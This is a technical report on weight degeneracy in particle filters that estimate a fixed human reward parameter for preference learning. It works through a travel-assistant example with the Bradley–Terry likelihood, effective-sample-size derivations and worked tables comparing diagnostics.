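# Weight degeneracy in particle methods that estimate fixed human reward parameters

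## Bayesian preference learning with a set of weighted particles

Particle methods represent uncertainty about an unknown quantity with a finite list of weighted guesses, and incoming data shift the weight toward the guesses that fit. Weight degeneracy occurs when a few guesses hold almost all the weight and the rest contribute almost nothing. This is hard to avoid when the unknown quantity never changes, and a common simplifying assumption is that a person's preferences don't change. Some agents that learn a person's preferences from that person's choices keep such a list and also use it to estimate their own uncertainty, so degeneracy can distort both what they believe and how confident they are.

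Consider a travel assistant, a program that books journeys for one traveller and has to find out what that traveller cares about. It describes each journey by three features: the price in hundreds of euros, the duration in hours and the number of changes. Write φ(x) for these three numbers in the case of journey x. The traveller's reward for x is then

R(x) = θ·φ(x) = θ_price · price + θ_duration · duration + θ_changes · changes

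where θ, the reward parameter, is a list of three coefficients, one for each feature. A traveller with θ = (−1.0, −0.2, −0.2) minds paying €100 more exactly as much as travelling five hours longer. The assistant cannot see θ. What it can do is put two journeys side by side and ask which one the traveller would rather take.

This set-up is standard. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses the same linear reward for robots that learn from a user's choices, and *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) uses it for delivery routes, with features that include distance, travel time and elevation. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) introduced a game in which an assistant picks flights for a user and learns from the user's remarks about them. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning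 in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used the game to test how well language models learn from the user's choices alone. Learning θ is more useful than only obeying the last instruction because θ also applies to journeys the traveller has never discussed.

The most important assumption is that θ stays fixed. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026), which estimates the preferences of a whole population from questionnaires, lists this as a formal assumption. It is an idealisation, since real travellers' preferences change, for example after a new baby or a pay rise. The assumption is useful because it makes an answer given in March equally good evidence in November.

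### Bayes' rule and the Bradley–Terry likelihood

The assistant starts from a prior, p(θ), a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each reward parameter is before the traveller has answered anything. It also needs a likelihood, p(answer | θ), the probability that a traveller with parameter θ would give a particular answer. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over θ given all the answers so far:

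p(θ | a₁, …, a_t) ∝ p(a_t | θ) · p(θ | a₁, …, a_{t−1})

The sign ∝ means that one still has to divide the right-hand side by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one. The posterior after one answer serves as the prior for the next. Since the rule only multiplies, the order of the answers doesn't affect the assistant's final posterior. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) use this property to test a language model in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. They shuffle the earlier rounds of the flight game and check whether the model's recommendations are as accurate as before.

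For pairwise questions the usual likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model:

p(A preferred to B | θ) = σ(β · θ·(φ(A) − φ(B))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, so the traveller is equally likely to pick either of two journeys with equal reward. The positive number β sets how reliably the traveller picks the better journey. If A has 0.8 more units of reward than B, the traveller picks A 52% of the time with β = 0.1, 69% with β = 1, and about 98% with β = 5. Standard practice is to use one fixed β for all of a person's feedback, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies it with how reliable each answer is likely to be.

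The simulated users in the flight game always choose their best flight, so each choice either fits a given θ or rules it out. Under the same rule, a human traveller who misread one departure time could permanently eliminate the true θ. A finite β allows for noise in the choices, so a surprising answer makes the true θ less probable without ruling it out.

The formula also leaves the baseline and scale of the reward undetermined. It depends only on differences in reward, so a constant added to every journey's reward cancels out. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), which gives each item its own score, removes this ambiguity by making the scores sum to zero. The scale is ambiguous because β and θ enter only as a product, so doubling every coefficient in θ and halving β leaves all the predicted answers the same. A traveller with strong preferences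 and inconsistent choices therefore looks the same as one with mild preferences and consistent choices. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) handles this by estimating β and dividing the fitted product by it. Tung and colleagues limit the length of θ to at most one. For the travel assistant, the simplest choice is to set β = 1 and include the scale in θ.

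### From the exact posterior to a list of guesses

An assistant can sometimes compute the posterior exactly. In the flight game, each simulated user strongly or weakly prefers high or low values of each of four features, or has no preference, which leaves 624 possible users. Qiu and colleagues keep a probability for each one. Their exact Bayesian assistant recommends the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

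Listing every possibility works with five values per feature because there are few combinations, but that scale is too coarse to express that a change is worth forty minutes. With a hundred values per feature, three features have a million combinations and six have a trillion. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how people learn what others value, starts with a full grid of combinations and replaces it with particles after checking on synthetic data that the two give matching posteriors.

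If θ can take any real values, its possible values cannot all be listed. After t answers, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by t logistic functions, one for each answer. Under Bradley–Terry, this product does not reduce to a standard distribution with a handful of parameters, and its normalising constant is an integral over every possible θ, with no closed form in general. Some models do have a simpler posterior. In their questionnaire system, Fukuda and Inoue track the chance that a respondent replies at all with a beta distribution, which requires only running counts of replies and non-replies. For the preferences themselves, they face an integral similar to the Bradley–Terry one and use a particle filter.

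The idea is to draw N candidate values θ_1, …, θ_N from the prior and give each the same weight, W_i = 1/N. Each candidate with its weight is a particle. When the traveller answers a question, the assistant updates every weight by

W_i ∝ W_i · p(answer | θ_i)

and then divides all the weights by their sum. This is Bayes' rule again, applied to N values of θ as if no others existed, and the awkward integral has become a sum of N terms. Statisticians call methods of this type sequential Monte Carlo, or particle filters. Burnat (2026), in *QUIVER*, follows the recipe closely in a system that helps a decision-maker choose among designs with competing objectives: fixed unknown coefficients, a logistic likelihood with noise parameter β, particles drawn once from the prior, and a multiplication after every answer.

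### One update by hand

Suppose the assistant has five particles, each with weight 0.2. It offers the traveller journey A, which costs €100 and takes nine hours with two changes, or journey B, which costs €300 and takes five hours with none. So φ(A) = (1, 9, 2), φ(B) = (3, 5, 0), and φ(A) − φ(B) = (−2, 4, 2). The traveller chooses A.

| Particle | θ (price, duration, changes) | Reward of A minus reward of B | Probability of choosing A | New weight |
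|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1.0, −0.2, −0.2) | 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.304 |
| 2 | (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | −2.0 | 0.119 | 0.052 |
| 3 | (−0.8, −0.3, −0.2) | 0.0 | 0.500 | 0.220 |
| 4 | (−0.2, −0.3, −0.8) | −2.4 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| 5 | (−1.5, −0.1, −0.3) | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.387 |

For particle 1 the reward gap is (−1.0)(−2) + (−0.2)(4) + (−0.2)(2) = 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 0.690. The old weights were all equal, so they cancel, and the new weight is 0.690 divided by the sum of the five probabilities, 2.273. The weight of particle 5, which penalizes high prices most, nearly doubles. The weight of particle 4, which penalizes changes most, falls to less than a fifth of its old value.

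One answer reverses the assistant's advice. Before the answer, the weighted average of the reward gap was −0.32, so the assistant would have recommended B. Afterwards, the average was +0.83, which favours A.

### What particles offer

The update takes only one likelihood evaluation per particle, however many questions the traveller has already answered. Tung and colleagues instead run a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) algorithm after each answer. The algorithm takes a random walk through the space of θ that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each run produces fresh values of θ, but it needs many steps, and each step ordinarily has to score a proposed θ against all the answers so far. Burnat cites the computation saved over MCMC as a reason for using particles.

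Particles can also represent a posterior of any shape. With Bradley–Terry answers and a bell-shaped prior, the posterior over θ has a single peak, though it is often skewed. If the assistant's prior has two clusters, such as backpackers and business travellers, the posterior can keep two peaks for some time. Particles can sit in both clusters, whereas a single bell curve would merge them into one kind of traveller that hardly exists. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026), in which experts answer questions about what causes what, uses particles partly because beliefs about causal structures tend to have several peaks.

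Most useful of all for an agent that must act and ask, quantities that are integrals in the exact theory become sums. The expected reward of journey x is approximately

Σ_i W_i · θ_i·φ(x)

and the assistant recommends whichever journey scores highest. The information gain of a question, meaning the expected fall in uncertainty about θ from its answer, is approximately

Σ_a Σ_i W_i · p(a | θ_i) · log₂[ p(a | θ_i) / Σ_j W_j · p(a | θ_j) ]

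where a runs over the possible answers. Bıyık and colleagues derive the version with equal weights and have a robot ask whichever question scores highest. For the choice between A and B above, computed before the traveller answers, the sum comes to about 0.32 bits; a question with two possible answers can never yield more than one. Sampling of this sort remains in use: *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also approximates the posterior by a finite set of samples when it selects queries for a robot to put to its user. Both sums, of course, are only as good as the list of θ values that goes into them.

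### A fixed parameter and a moving state

Particle filters have done very well at tracking things that move. Let the unknown be a vehicle's position on a road, and let each particle be a guess at that position. A sensor reading arrives, and the filter reweights the guesses just as the travel assistant does. It then copies the heavy particles and drops the light ones, a step called resampling. Then the vehicle drives on, and the filter moves every particle according to a model of the motion:

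x_t = x_{t−1} + v_t + ε_t

Here v_t is the distance the vehicle should have covered, and ε_t is a random error that accounts for effects such as wheel slip and uneven tarmac. Each particle gets its own draw of ε_t, so two copies that shared a position end up a metre or two apart, which gives the filter new guesses to weigh against the next reading. This spreading is part of the model, because real vehicles drift, rather than a repair added to it.

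In their review *On Particle Methods for Parameter Estimation in State-Space Models*, Kantas, Doucet and colleagues (2015) attribute the success of particle filters in tracking to exponential forgetting, which means that the starting point's influence on the current belief shrinks geometrically with time, so old errors fade. In a model with this property, the error in the estimate of a vehicle's recent positions stays bounded however long it drives. Some models lack the property, and the bound typically worsens exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, so particle filters are not guaranteed to work well even in tracking.

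For the traveller, the corresponding equation is

θ_t = θ_{t−1}

with no error term. Nothing moves the particles, so nothing spreads them. As Kantas and colleagues put it, the algorithm explores the parameter space "only in the initial step". *Central limit theorem for sequential Monte Carlo methods* contains the same diagnosis, with the further remark that most of the values in that first draw presumably lie far from the true one. Nor can the assistant hope for forgetting to come to its rescue. A fixed θ is precisely the case in which old answers ought to keep their force, so the feature that protects the vehicle tracker is missing here for a perfectly good reason.

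The traveller's answer changed only the last column of the table, and further answers would also leave the θ column unchanged. Suppose the traveller's true parameter is (−1.2, −0.4, −0.1), which matches no row. As the answers accumulate and the questions cover all three features, the exact posterior concentrates on that point, while the assistant's belief can only concentrate on whichever of its original guesses best explains the answers. A longer list would probably contain a better guess, but the assistant would still draw it up before the traveller had answered anything, and the basic method has no way of adding to it.

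## Why a few particles end up with all the weight

Every answer multiplies a particle's weight by the probability that its θ gave to that answer. Take two particles that start with equal weights. After n answers, the logarithm of the ratio between their weights is

log(W_i / W_j) = Σ_{k=1…n} log[ p(a_k | θ_i) / p(a_k | θ_j) ]

The constant that makes the weights sum to one is the same for both particles, so it cancels in their ratio. As long as the assistant keeps asking broadly similar questions, the terms in the log ratio have a steady average. Their sum then grows roughly in proportion to n, so the ratio itself grows roughly exponentially.

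Two of the five particles from the worked example show how quickly this can happen. A traveller whose true parameter is (−1.2, −0.4, −0.1) picks journey A over journey B with probability 0.646. Particle 1 puts that probability at 0.690, and particle 4 puts it at 0.083. If the assistant keeps offering pairs of journeys that differ in the same way, each answer adds on average

0.646 · log(0.690/0.083) + 0.354 · log(0.310/0.917) ≈ 0.98

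to the log ratio. After ten answers that comes to 9.8, or odds of about 18,000 to one in favour of particle 1. Particle 3, which puts the probability at one half, is much harder to shake off. It loses only 0.039 per answer to particle 1, so a tenfold gap takes about sixty answers to open, and until roughly the hundredth answer luck matters more than the trend.

The closer a particle's predictions are to the truth, the more slowly it loses weight. Near the true θ, the average loss per answer is proportional to the square of the particle's distance from θ. After n answers, the particles that still hold appreciable weight are therefore those within a distance proportional to 1/√n. With d coefficients, the number of these particles falls in proportion to n^(−d/2), which is slower than the exponential fall in the weight of any particular bad guess. Four times as many answers halve the distance,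 which leaves half of these particles if there is one coefficient and one in 64 if there are six.

The exact posterior narrows at the same 1/√n rate, as it should, because the assistant becomes more certain as it learns. But the particles stay where they were drawn from the prior, so fewer and fewer of them lie where the posterior is concentrated.

### The Gaussian case

The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size, or ESS:

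ESS = 1 / Σ_i W_i²

If k particles share the weight equally and the rest have none, the ESS is k. It ranges from 1 to N. The five weights in the worked example give an ESS of 3.4 after one answer. The ESS misses some problems, but it is easy to calculate with.

Write L(θ) for the likelihood of all the answers so far. Each weight is L(θ_i) divided by the sum of all the likelihoods, so the ESS equals (Σ L)² / Σ L². With many particles, both sums settle near averages over the prior. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, write the result as

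ESS ≈ N/ρ, where ρ = E[L²] / E[L]²

Both averages have closed forms if the prior and the likelihood are bell curves. Start with one coefficient. Let the prior have mean zero and variance τ², and let the likelihood be proportional to exp(−(θ − m)²/2v), which peaks at m and has variance v. A product of Bradley–Terry terms is not exactly a bell curve, though it approaches one as answers accumulate. Squaring L halves its variance, so the two integrals are

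E[L] = √(v/(v + τ²)) · exp(−m² / (2(v + τ²)))

E[L²] = √(v/(v + 2τ²)) · exp(−m² / (v + 2τ²))

Now set r = τ²/v, which compares the evidence in the answers with the evidence in the prior. Squaring the first expression and dividing by the second gives

ESS/N ≈ √(1 + 2r)/(1 + r) · exp( −(m²/τ²) · r² / ((1 + r)(1 + 2r)) )

The first factor accounts for the loss from a narrower posterior, whose variance, τ²/(1 + r), shrinks as r grows. The exponential accounts for the loss when the peak is away from the prior's centre, where particles are sparser. As r grows, the exponential levels off at exp(−m²/2τ²), while the first factor keeps falling as √(2/r). With d independent coefficients, the fractions multiply, so the ESS falls as r^(−d/2).

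Agapiou and colleagues derive the exact reciprocal of this formula for a family of linear Gaussian problems. The rate does not depend on the likelihood being Gaussian. *Central limit theorem for sequential Monte Carlo methods* assumes only that the model is regular enough for the best-fitting parameter to converge in the usual way. Under that assumption, the variance of a particle estimate without resampling grows as n^(d/2 − 1). The posterior variance shrinks as 1/n, so the ratio of the two grows as n^(d/2), the same power as before.

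According to that paper, particles that carry the whole history of a moving state also degenerate exponentially fast without resampling, whereas particles for a fixed parameter degenerate only polynomially. Each time step adds another unknown to the history, but the travel assistant's θ keeps the same few coefficients. Particle methods still work for vehicle tracking because trackers resample and need only the latest position.

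To put numbers into the formula, give the assistant three more features (departure hour, luggage fee and carbon emissions), which makes d = 6. It has 2,000 particles, β = 1, and a prior variance of 1 for each coefficient. Suppose the features of two journeys differ by the vector x. The traveller's choice between them then sharpens the likelihood in the direction of x by

p(1 − p)|x|²

where p is the probability of picking the first journey. The product p(1 − p) is at most a quarter, when the traveller is equally likely to pick either. If x has length 2, one such answer contributes a total of 1, and questions that cover all six directions evenly contribute a sixth to each. So v = 6/n and r = n/6. With three features, the same reasoning gives r = n/3.

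| Answers | Six features, peak at the prior's centre | Six features, \|m\|² = 6τ² | Three features, \|m\|² = 3τ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 844 | 310 | 372 |
| 12 | 343 | 69 | 149 |
| 30 | 57 | 5.9 | 39 |
| 60 | 10.5 | 0.8 | 14 |
| 120 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

The first column of results is the best case, a traveller whose tastes sit exactly at the centre of the prior. The other two are more realistic, because a θ drawn at random from the prior has an average squared length of dτ². For an ordinary traveller with six features, sixty well-chosen questions are enough to make a set of 2,000 particles degenerate. The true ESS cannot be below one. The formula gives 0.8 because it replaces sums by averages, and this approximation fails when only one or two particles lie near the peak. In practice, a figure below one means that a single particle holds most of the weight.

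Even the best-case effective sample size of 10.5 is poor. Agapiou and colleagues show that when this type of estimate is used for a probability, its root-mean-square error is at most √(ρ/N), which is 0.31 after sixty answers. The actual error may well be smaller, but a bound of 31 percentage points is not much use to an assistant that has to say how likely the traveller is to prefer the train.

### How much information a particle set can absorb

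The same collapse can be expressed in terms of information. Statisticians speak of importance sampling when weighted draws from one distribution stand in for another, and the travel assistant does exactly this when it uses draws from the prior to represent the posterior. The relevant distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior:

D = average of log[ posterior(θ) / prior(θ) ], with θ drawn from the posterior

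Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that about exp(D) draws are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates, provided the log ratio stays close to its average. They also prove a version for weights that sum to one, as the assistant's do. With far fewer draws than that, the particle set will probably give probability one to a region that is unlikely under the exact posterior. They also sketch why single particles dominate when there are too few draws, which is that the sum of all the weights is then of the same order as the largest weight.

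For the Gaussian case, D is a sum over coefficients of

½ · [ log(1 + r) − r/(1 + r) + (m²/τ²) · r²/(1 + r)² ]

With six features and the ordinary traveller, this comes to 6.9 after sixty answers and 9.0 after 120. The corresponding thresholds are about 1,040 and 8,100 particles, so the assistant's 2,000 are above the first and below the second. The thresholds are not sharp, however. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the bounds in Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem also include the probability that the log ratio strays from the average, which the theorem's one-line summary omits. In this example, a typical deviation changes the required number of particles by a factor of five or six in either direction.

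The ESS formula is stricter, requiring about 2,570 draws for one effective particle after sixty answers, while exp(D) is only 1,040. Agapiou and colleagues show that ρ is never smaller than exp(D), and it can be far larger. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, draws from a hundred tosses of a fair coin are reweighted to represent a hundred tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their formulas give a required sample of about 3,700 by the divergence and 2.8 million by the variance. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the difference to rare, very large weights, which dominate second moments but have less effect on the average of the logarithm. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives minimum sample sizes from both quantities. For the travel assistant, the choice matters little because both numbers grow as n^(d/2) as the answers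 come in.

Dividing D by log 2 converts it to bits. The answer to a question with two options carries at most one bit on average, so even if every answer ruled out exactly half of the remaining particles, reducing 2,048 (2^11) particles to one would take eleven answers. Real answers are noisier and carry less information. The choice between journeys A and B provided 0.32 bits, and at that rate eleven bits would take about 34 answers. The rate also drops as the assistant learns. In the six-feature example, the first sixty answers yield about ten bits and the next sixty only three.

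Eleven is a minimum for the average case. An answer to which the assistant assigned a 1% probability can carry up to 6.6 bits by itself, so a traveller with unusual tastes can make a particle set degenerate much sooner.

### What speeds the collapse

Adding features worsens weight degeneracy faster than anything else. When an ordinary traveller has given ten maximally informative answers per feature, the formula implies that each coefficient cuts the remaining particles to 27%. Two features therefore leave 7% of the particles, six leave 0.04%, and twelve leave about 15 in every hundred million.

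Agapiou and colleagues nevertheless complain that blaming "dimension" is empty until one says which dimension. They propose an effective dimension, which in the present notation is

Σ_j r_j / (1 + r_j)

A coefficient that the answers determine precisely contributes almost 1 to this sum, and one they barely constrain contributes almost 0. An assistant may list twenty features but ask only about trade-offs between price and duration. If r is 10 for those two and zero for the other eighteen, the effective dimension is 1.8, and about 146 of the 2,000 particles still count. The other eighteen features don't reduce that number until the assistant starts asking about them. The same paper also shows that the required number of particles grows exponentially with the number of well-determined directions, but only as a power of how well the data determine each one. *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap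 particle filter in high dimensions* (Bickel, Li and Bengtsson, 2008) reaches a similar conclusion with a slightly different definition. If the sum of the signal strengths over all directions stays finite, the weights don't collapse, even when the number of directions grows without limit.

The weights collapse faster when the assistant asks more informative questions, so an assistant that selects the most informative question each time reaches degeneracy soonest. A question that the traveller would answer the same way 95% of the time has p(1 − p) = 0.0475, against 0.25 for an even choice. An assistant that asked only questions this predictable would need more than 300 answers to reach the state that even choices produce in sixty, because it would learn much less from each answer.

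Lamberti, Petetin and colleagues (2017) found the same effect in *Semi-independent resampling for particle filtering*, when tracking a moving target by its range and bearing. A standard filter with 2,575 particles tended to degenerate when the sensor was very accurate, because almost every guess at the target's position was incompatible with the reading. The filter began to work only once they made the measurements noisier.

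The third influence is β, the assumed reliability of the traveller's choices. The information in an answer is proportional to β², so an assistant that sets β at 2 when it should be 1 treats each answer to an evenly balanced question as if it were four. In the best case of the table, the ESS after sixty answers drops from 10.5 to 0.2. There is another way to see this. Because only the product of β and θ matters, doubling β has the same effect as doubling the prior's standard deviation for every coefficient. With six features, this spreads the same 2,000 particles over a space 64 times as large. (A wrong β distorts the exact posterior as well, but that is a fault of the choice model and would remain with infinitely many particles.)

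Giving each answer less influence, for instance by raising its likelihood to a power between zero and one, slows the collapse of the weights. Bickel and colleagues consider this method for filters with very many dimensions and conclude that a fixed power does not prevent the collapse. For the travel assistant, it would also discard evidence that the traveller made an effort to provide.

### Would more particles solve it?

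The obvious objection is that 2,000 particles is a small number for a modern computer. The Gaussian formula shows how many the assistant would need to keep an ESS of 100 for an ordinary traveller:

| Features | After 60 answers | After 600 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14,000 | 450,000 |
| 6 | 260,000 | 250 million |
| 12 | 12 million | 10 trillion |

When the reward has few features, a designer with enough computing time can deal with weight degeneracy by drawing a very large set of particles from the prior. With three features, 14,000 particles are no burden, and even 450,000 are manageable. *Central limit theorem for sequential Monte Carlo methods* similarly recommends plain reweighting for short series of observations when the parameter has few dimensions.

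The objection fails with twelve features. An assistant that also learns from past bookings could have six hundred choices on file for one person. Handling that many answers would take ten trillion particles, which is out of the question for a program that books train tickets. Doubling the computing power would allow only about 12% more answers, because with twelve features and many answers, the number of particles has to grow as the sixth power of the number of answers.

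*Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (Bengtsson, Bickel and Li, 2008) tests the objection with simulations. Each of d unknowns had a bell-shaped prior and a single observation whose noise was as wide as the prior, so r was only 1 for each unknown. As d rose from 10 to 50 and then to 100, the number of particles rose from 316 to 17,676 and then to 100,000. Across 400 runs of each setting, the largest weight after a single update still moved towards one as d increased. This result matches a proof by Bickel and colleagues that, in the Gaussian case, the largest weight tends to one unless the number of particles grows exponentially with the dimension.

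The weights can collapse even without the bell curve's thin tails, which sharply reduce the weight of a bad guess. Bengtsson and colleagues tested this with noise from the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often and so reduces the weight of bad guesses less. The weights collapsed more slowly, but they still collapsed, in runs with up to 400 unknowns and 3.2 million particles. A preference learner rarely has 400 well-determined coefficients, so these results are useful to the travel assistant mainly as a warning about what happens as the number of coefficients grows, and the table is a better guide to its own situation.

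## Measuring degeneracy and what the measures miss

When the values in a particle set hardly differ, the assistant may have learned a lot about the reward parameters, or the set may have failed. A set can fail through weight degeneracy, where the values differ but one particle holds nearly all the weight, or through sample impoverishment, where the weights are equal but the particles are copies of a few values.

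In the Gaussian calculation for the six-feature assistant, sixty answers reduce the standard deviation of the coefficient for the number of changes from 1 under the prior to 0.30 under the exact posterior. Suppose this coefficient's exact posterior is centred on −0.5 and the assistant has only five particles.

| Condition | Values of θ_changes | Weights | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight degeneracy | −0.1, −0.9, −1.4, 0.3, 1.2 | 0.996, then 0.001 each | 0.06 |
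| Sample impoverishment | −0.1, five times | 0.2 each | 0 |
| Legitimate concentration | −0.92, −0.66, −0.50, −0.35, −0.09 | 0.2 each | 0.28 |

With weight degeneracy, the other four values are still on the list, so a run of contrary answers could restore their weight. Impoverishment removes them, and they stay lost unless something supplies new values. Legitimate concentration needs no repair, because the assistant is about as certain as the answers justify.

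Papers use different terms for these problems. *Online state and parameter estimation in Dynamic Generalised Linear Models* (2016) distinguishes weight degeneracy from "particle impoverishment", as this report does. *A review of sequential Monte Carlo methods for real-time disease modeling* (2024) uses "particle degeneracy" to mean uneven weights, while *Finite Sample Complexity of Sequential Monte Carlo Estimators* (2018) uses it to mean particles that share a value after resampling.

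### Where the effective sample size comes from

For weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04, the squares add up to 0.3552, so the effective sample size, 1/Σ W_i², is 2.8. In *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, Martino and Elvira (2026) interpret this as the average number of pairs one must draw, with replacement and in proportion to weight, until both draws in a pair pick the same particle.

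The formula began as an approximation to a ratio of variances. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace it to a 1992 technical report by Kong and a 1994 article by Kong, Liu and Wong. Let h(θ) be a quantity that the assistant wants to average over its beliefs, such as the reward of a journey, and let I be the exact posterior average. If the assistant could draw N values of θ directly from the posterior, the variance of their plain average would be

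(1/N) · E[(h − I)²]

where E is an average over the posterior. The assistant actually has N draws from the prior, which it has to weight by w, the ratio of posterior to prior density. The variance of the weighted average is approximately

(1/N) · E[w · (h − I)²]

The ESS is N times the first variance divided by the second. It is therefore the number of direct posterior draws that would be as accurate as the N weighted ones. If w is unrelated to (h − I)², the second average splits into E[w] · E[(h − I)²], and h cancels:

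ESS ≈ N / E[w]

The last step estimates E[w] from the particles, which gives 1/Σ W_i². Elvira and colleagues could not find a published derivation of this step and cite a 2010 blog post by one of them instead.

The derivation neglects the bias of the weighted average, which can be large when there are few particles. It approximates the variance of a ratio by the leading terms of a series, and it assumes that the weights are unrelated to h. Kong, Liu and Wong conceded that the term they dropped might not be negligible. The derivation also assumes independent draws from a single distribution, which is true of the travel assistant only until it first resamples.

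To see how much this matters, Elvira and colleagues estimated the mean of a standard Gaussian using draws from a different Gaussian. When the second Gaussian had the wrong centre, the formula always overstated the true ESS, and the gap grew with the distance between the centres. When it had the wrong width, the formula sometimes understated the true ESS. The travel assistant draws from a prior much wider than its posterior. In the Gaussian case with the posterior at the prior's centre and many particles, the true ESS for a coefficient's mean is (1 + 2r)/(1 + r) times the formula's value. With r = 10, the formula understates the true ESS by a factor of 1.9. An error of that size is tolerable in a warning signal, but the formula has more serious problems.

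### What a high ESS can hide

Suppose the assistant resamples the five weighted particles above and draws three copies of the first and two of the second. Each copy gets a weight of 0.2, so the ESS rises from 2.8 to its maximum of 5, although only two values of θ remain. Elvira and colleagues point out that the formula would give N even if resampling copied one particle N times.

The fault follows from a property that Martino and Elvira require of any such measure: repeating a list of weights M times must multiply the ESS by M. This is reasonable if the repeated weights belong to different values of θ, but it also lets the assistant double its ESS by storing every particle twice. Adding up the weights of identical particles before applying the formula fixes this. The five resampled particles then reduce to two distinct ones with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the ESS is 1.9.

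*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) plots the ESS of a system that learns, among other things, how strongly AI judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. The system uses 300 particles for these fixed biases. The ESS falls for 20 to 60 items at a time, once to about 75, and returns to nearly 300 whenever the system resamples. The paper calls this saw-tooth pattern the hallmark of healthy filtering. The declines show how quickly the weights become uneven, but the recoveries are uninformative because resampling equalises the weights, which raises the ESS to the same level whether the particles hold 300 distinct values or three. The system also makes MCMC moves, which may well keep the values distinct, but the ESS does not measure this.

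ESS can also be high when no particles lie where most of the probability is. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example. Suppose there are 10,000 possible values of θ, all equally likely under the prior, and after the human's answers one value has just over half of the posterior probability while the others share the rest equally. An assistant that draws 100 particles from the prior has a 99% chance of missing that value. If it does, all its weights are equal and its ESS is 100, even though its particles miss just over half of the posterior probability.

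Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, demonstrate the problem on a distribution with five separate peaks. They drew 500 samples from each of five bell curves. The ESS was 79% of its maximum with one curve on each peak, and still 73% with all five on the same peak. They propose a measure that also accounts for how close the samples from different curves are to one another, which fell from 5.0 in the first case to 1.0 in the second. However, it counts only the groups of samples that exist, so it doesn't indicate how many peaks the distribution has. When six curves covered only two places, it gave 2.0.

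The ESS is a single number for the whole particle set, but the same set can estimate one quantity well and another badly. Suppose that only the particles with weights 0.06 and 0.04 imply that the traveller would pay €80 to avoid a change. The assistant then puts the probability of this at 10%, and that estimate depends on only two particles, although the ESS of the whole set is 2.8. Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the size of h at that particle, then rescaling the weights to sum to one before computing the ESS. Here h is 1 for those two particles and 0 for the others, which gives an ESS of 1.9.

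Even a perfect particle set can miss rare possibilities. If the assistant had 2,000 independent draws from the exact posterior, its ESS would correctly be 2,000. But a preference with a posterior probability of 1 in 2,000 would have only one particle on average, and a 37% chance of having none. This matters when the assistant has to rule out a booking the traveller would hate.

### Weight entropy, the largest weight and distinct values

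Other measures of the weights differ mainly in how much influence they give to the heaviest particles. The entropy of the weights is

H = −Σ_i W_i · log W_i

and exp(H), called the perplexity, is another count of effective particles. It is 3.4 for the five weights above. One divided by the largest weight gives 2. Martino and Elvira place both measures, together with the ESS, in a single family:

(Σ_i W_i^b)^(1/(1−b))

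The perplexity is the limit as b approaches 1, the ESS is the case b = 2, and one over the largest weight is the limit as b goes to infinity. The count never rises as b increases. In two simulated settings, values of b above 2 gave counts closest to the true ratio of variances, which suggests that the usual ESS is often too high.

The entropy H also gives the particle set's own estimate of D, the divergence from prior to posterior introduced in the previous section. This estimate, log N − H, cannot exceed log N, which is 7.6 for 2,000 particles, whereas the Gaussian calculation put D at 9.0 after an ordinary traveller had given 120 answers. The estimate is therefore too low exactly when the assistant needs a warning. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that any diagnostic that is itself an importance sampling estimate is unlikely to be reliable when importance sampling fails.

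They recommend the average largest weight instead. For the travel assistant, this would mean drawing a new particle set from the prior many times, reweighting each set by all the answers so far, and averaging the largest weights. An average below some threshold, such as 0.01, would suggest that the set is large enough. In their coin-tossing example, the usual variance estimate was small even when the actual error was large, but the average largest weight, computed from 500 repetitions, identified the samples that were too small. They prove that the average largest weight must be small if the estimates are accurate. However, it can also be small when the estimates are inaccurate, as in their example of the single important value, where every weight is 1/100.

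Unlike any of these measures, counting the distinct values detects copies. Golightly, Heaps and colleagues (2025), in *Nested ensemble Kalman filter for static parameter inference in nonlinear state-space models*, note that the number of distinct parameter particles falls exponentially over time unless the filter creates new ones. Counting separately for each coefficient is best, because if the assistant copies whole particles and then varies only their price coefficients, it may have 1,600 distinct versions of θ but only twelve distinct coefficients for the number of changes.

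The following table applies the measures to 2,000 particles in five conditions.

| Condition | Perplexity | ESS | 1 / largest weight | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particle holds 97%, the rest share 3% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2,000 |
| One particle holds 10%, the rest share 90% | 1,294 | 96 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Equal weights, copies of twelve values | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 12 |
| Equal weights, all in one of the posterior's two clusters | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
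| Equal weights, drawn from the exact posterior | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

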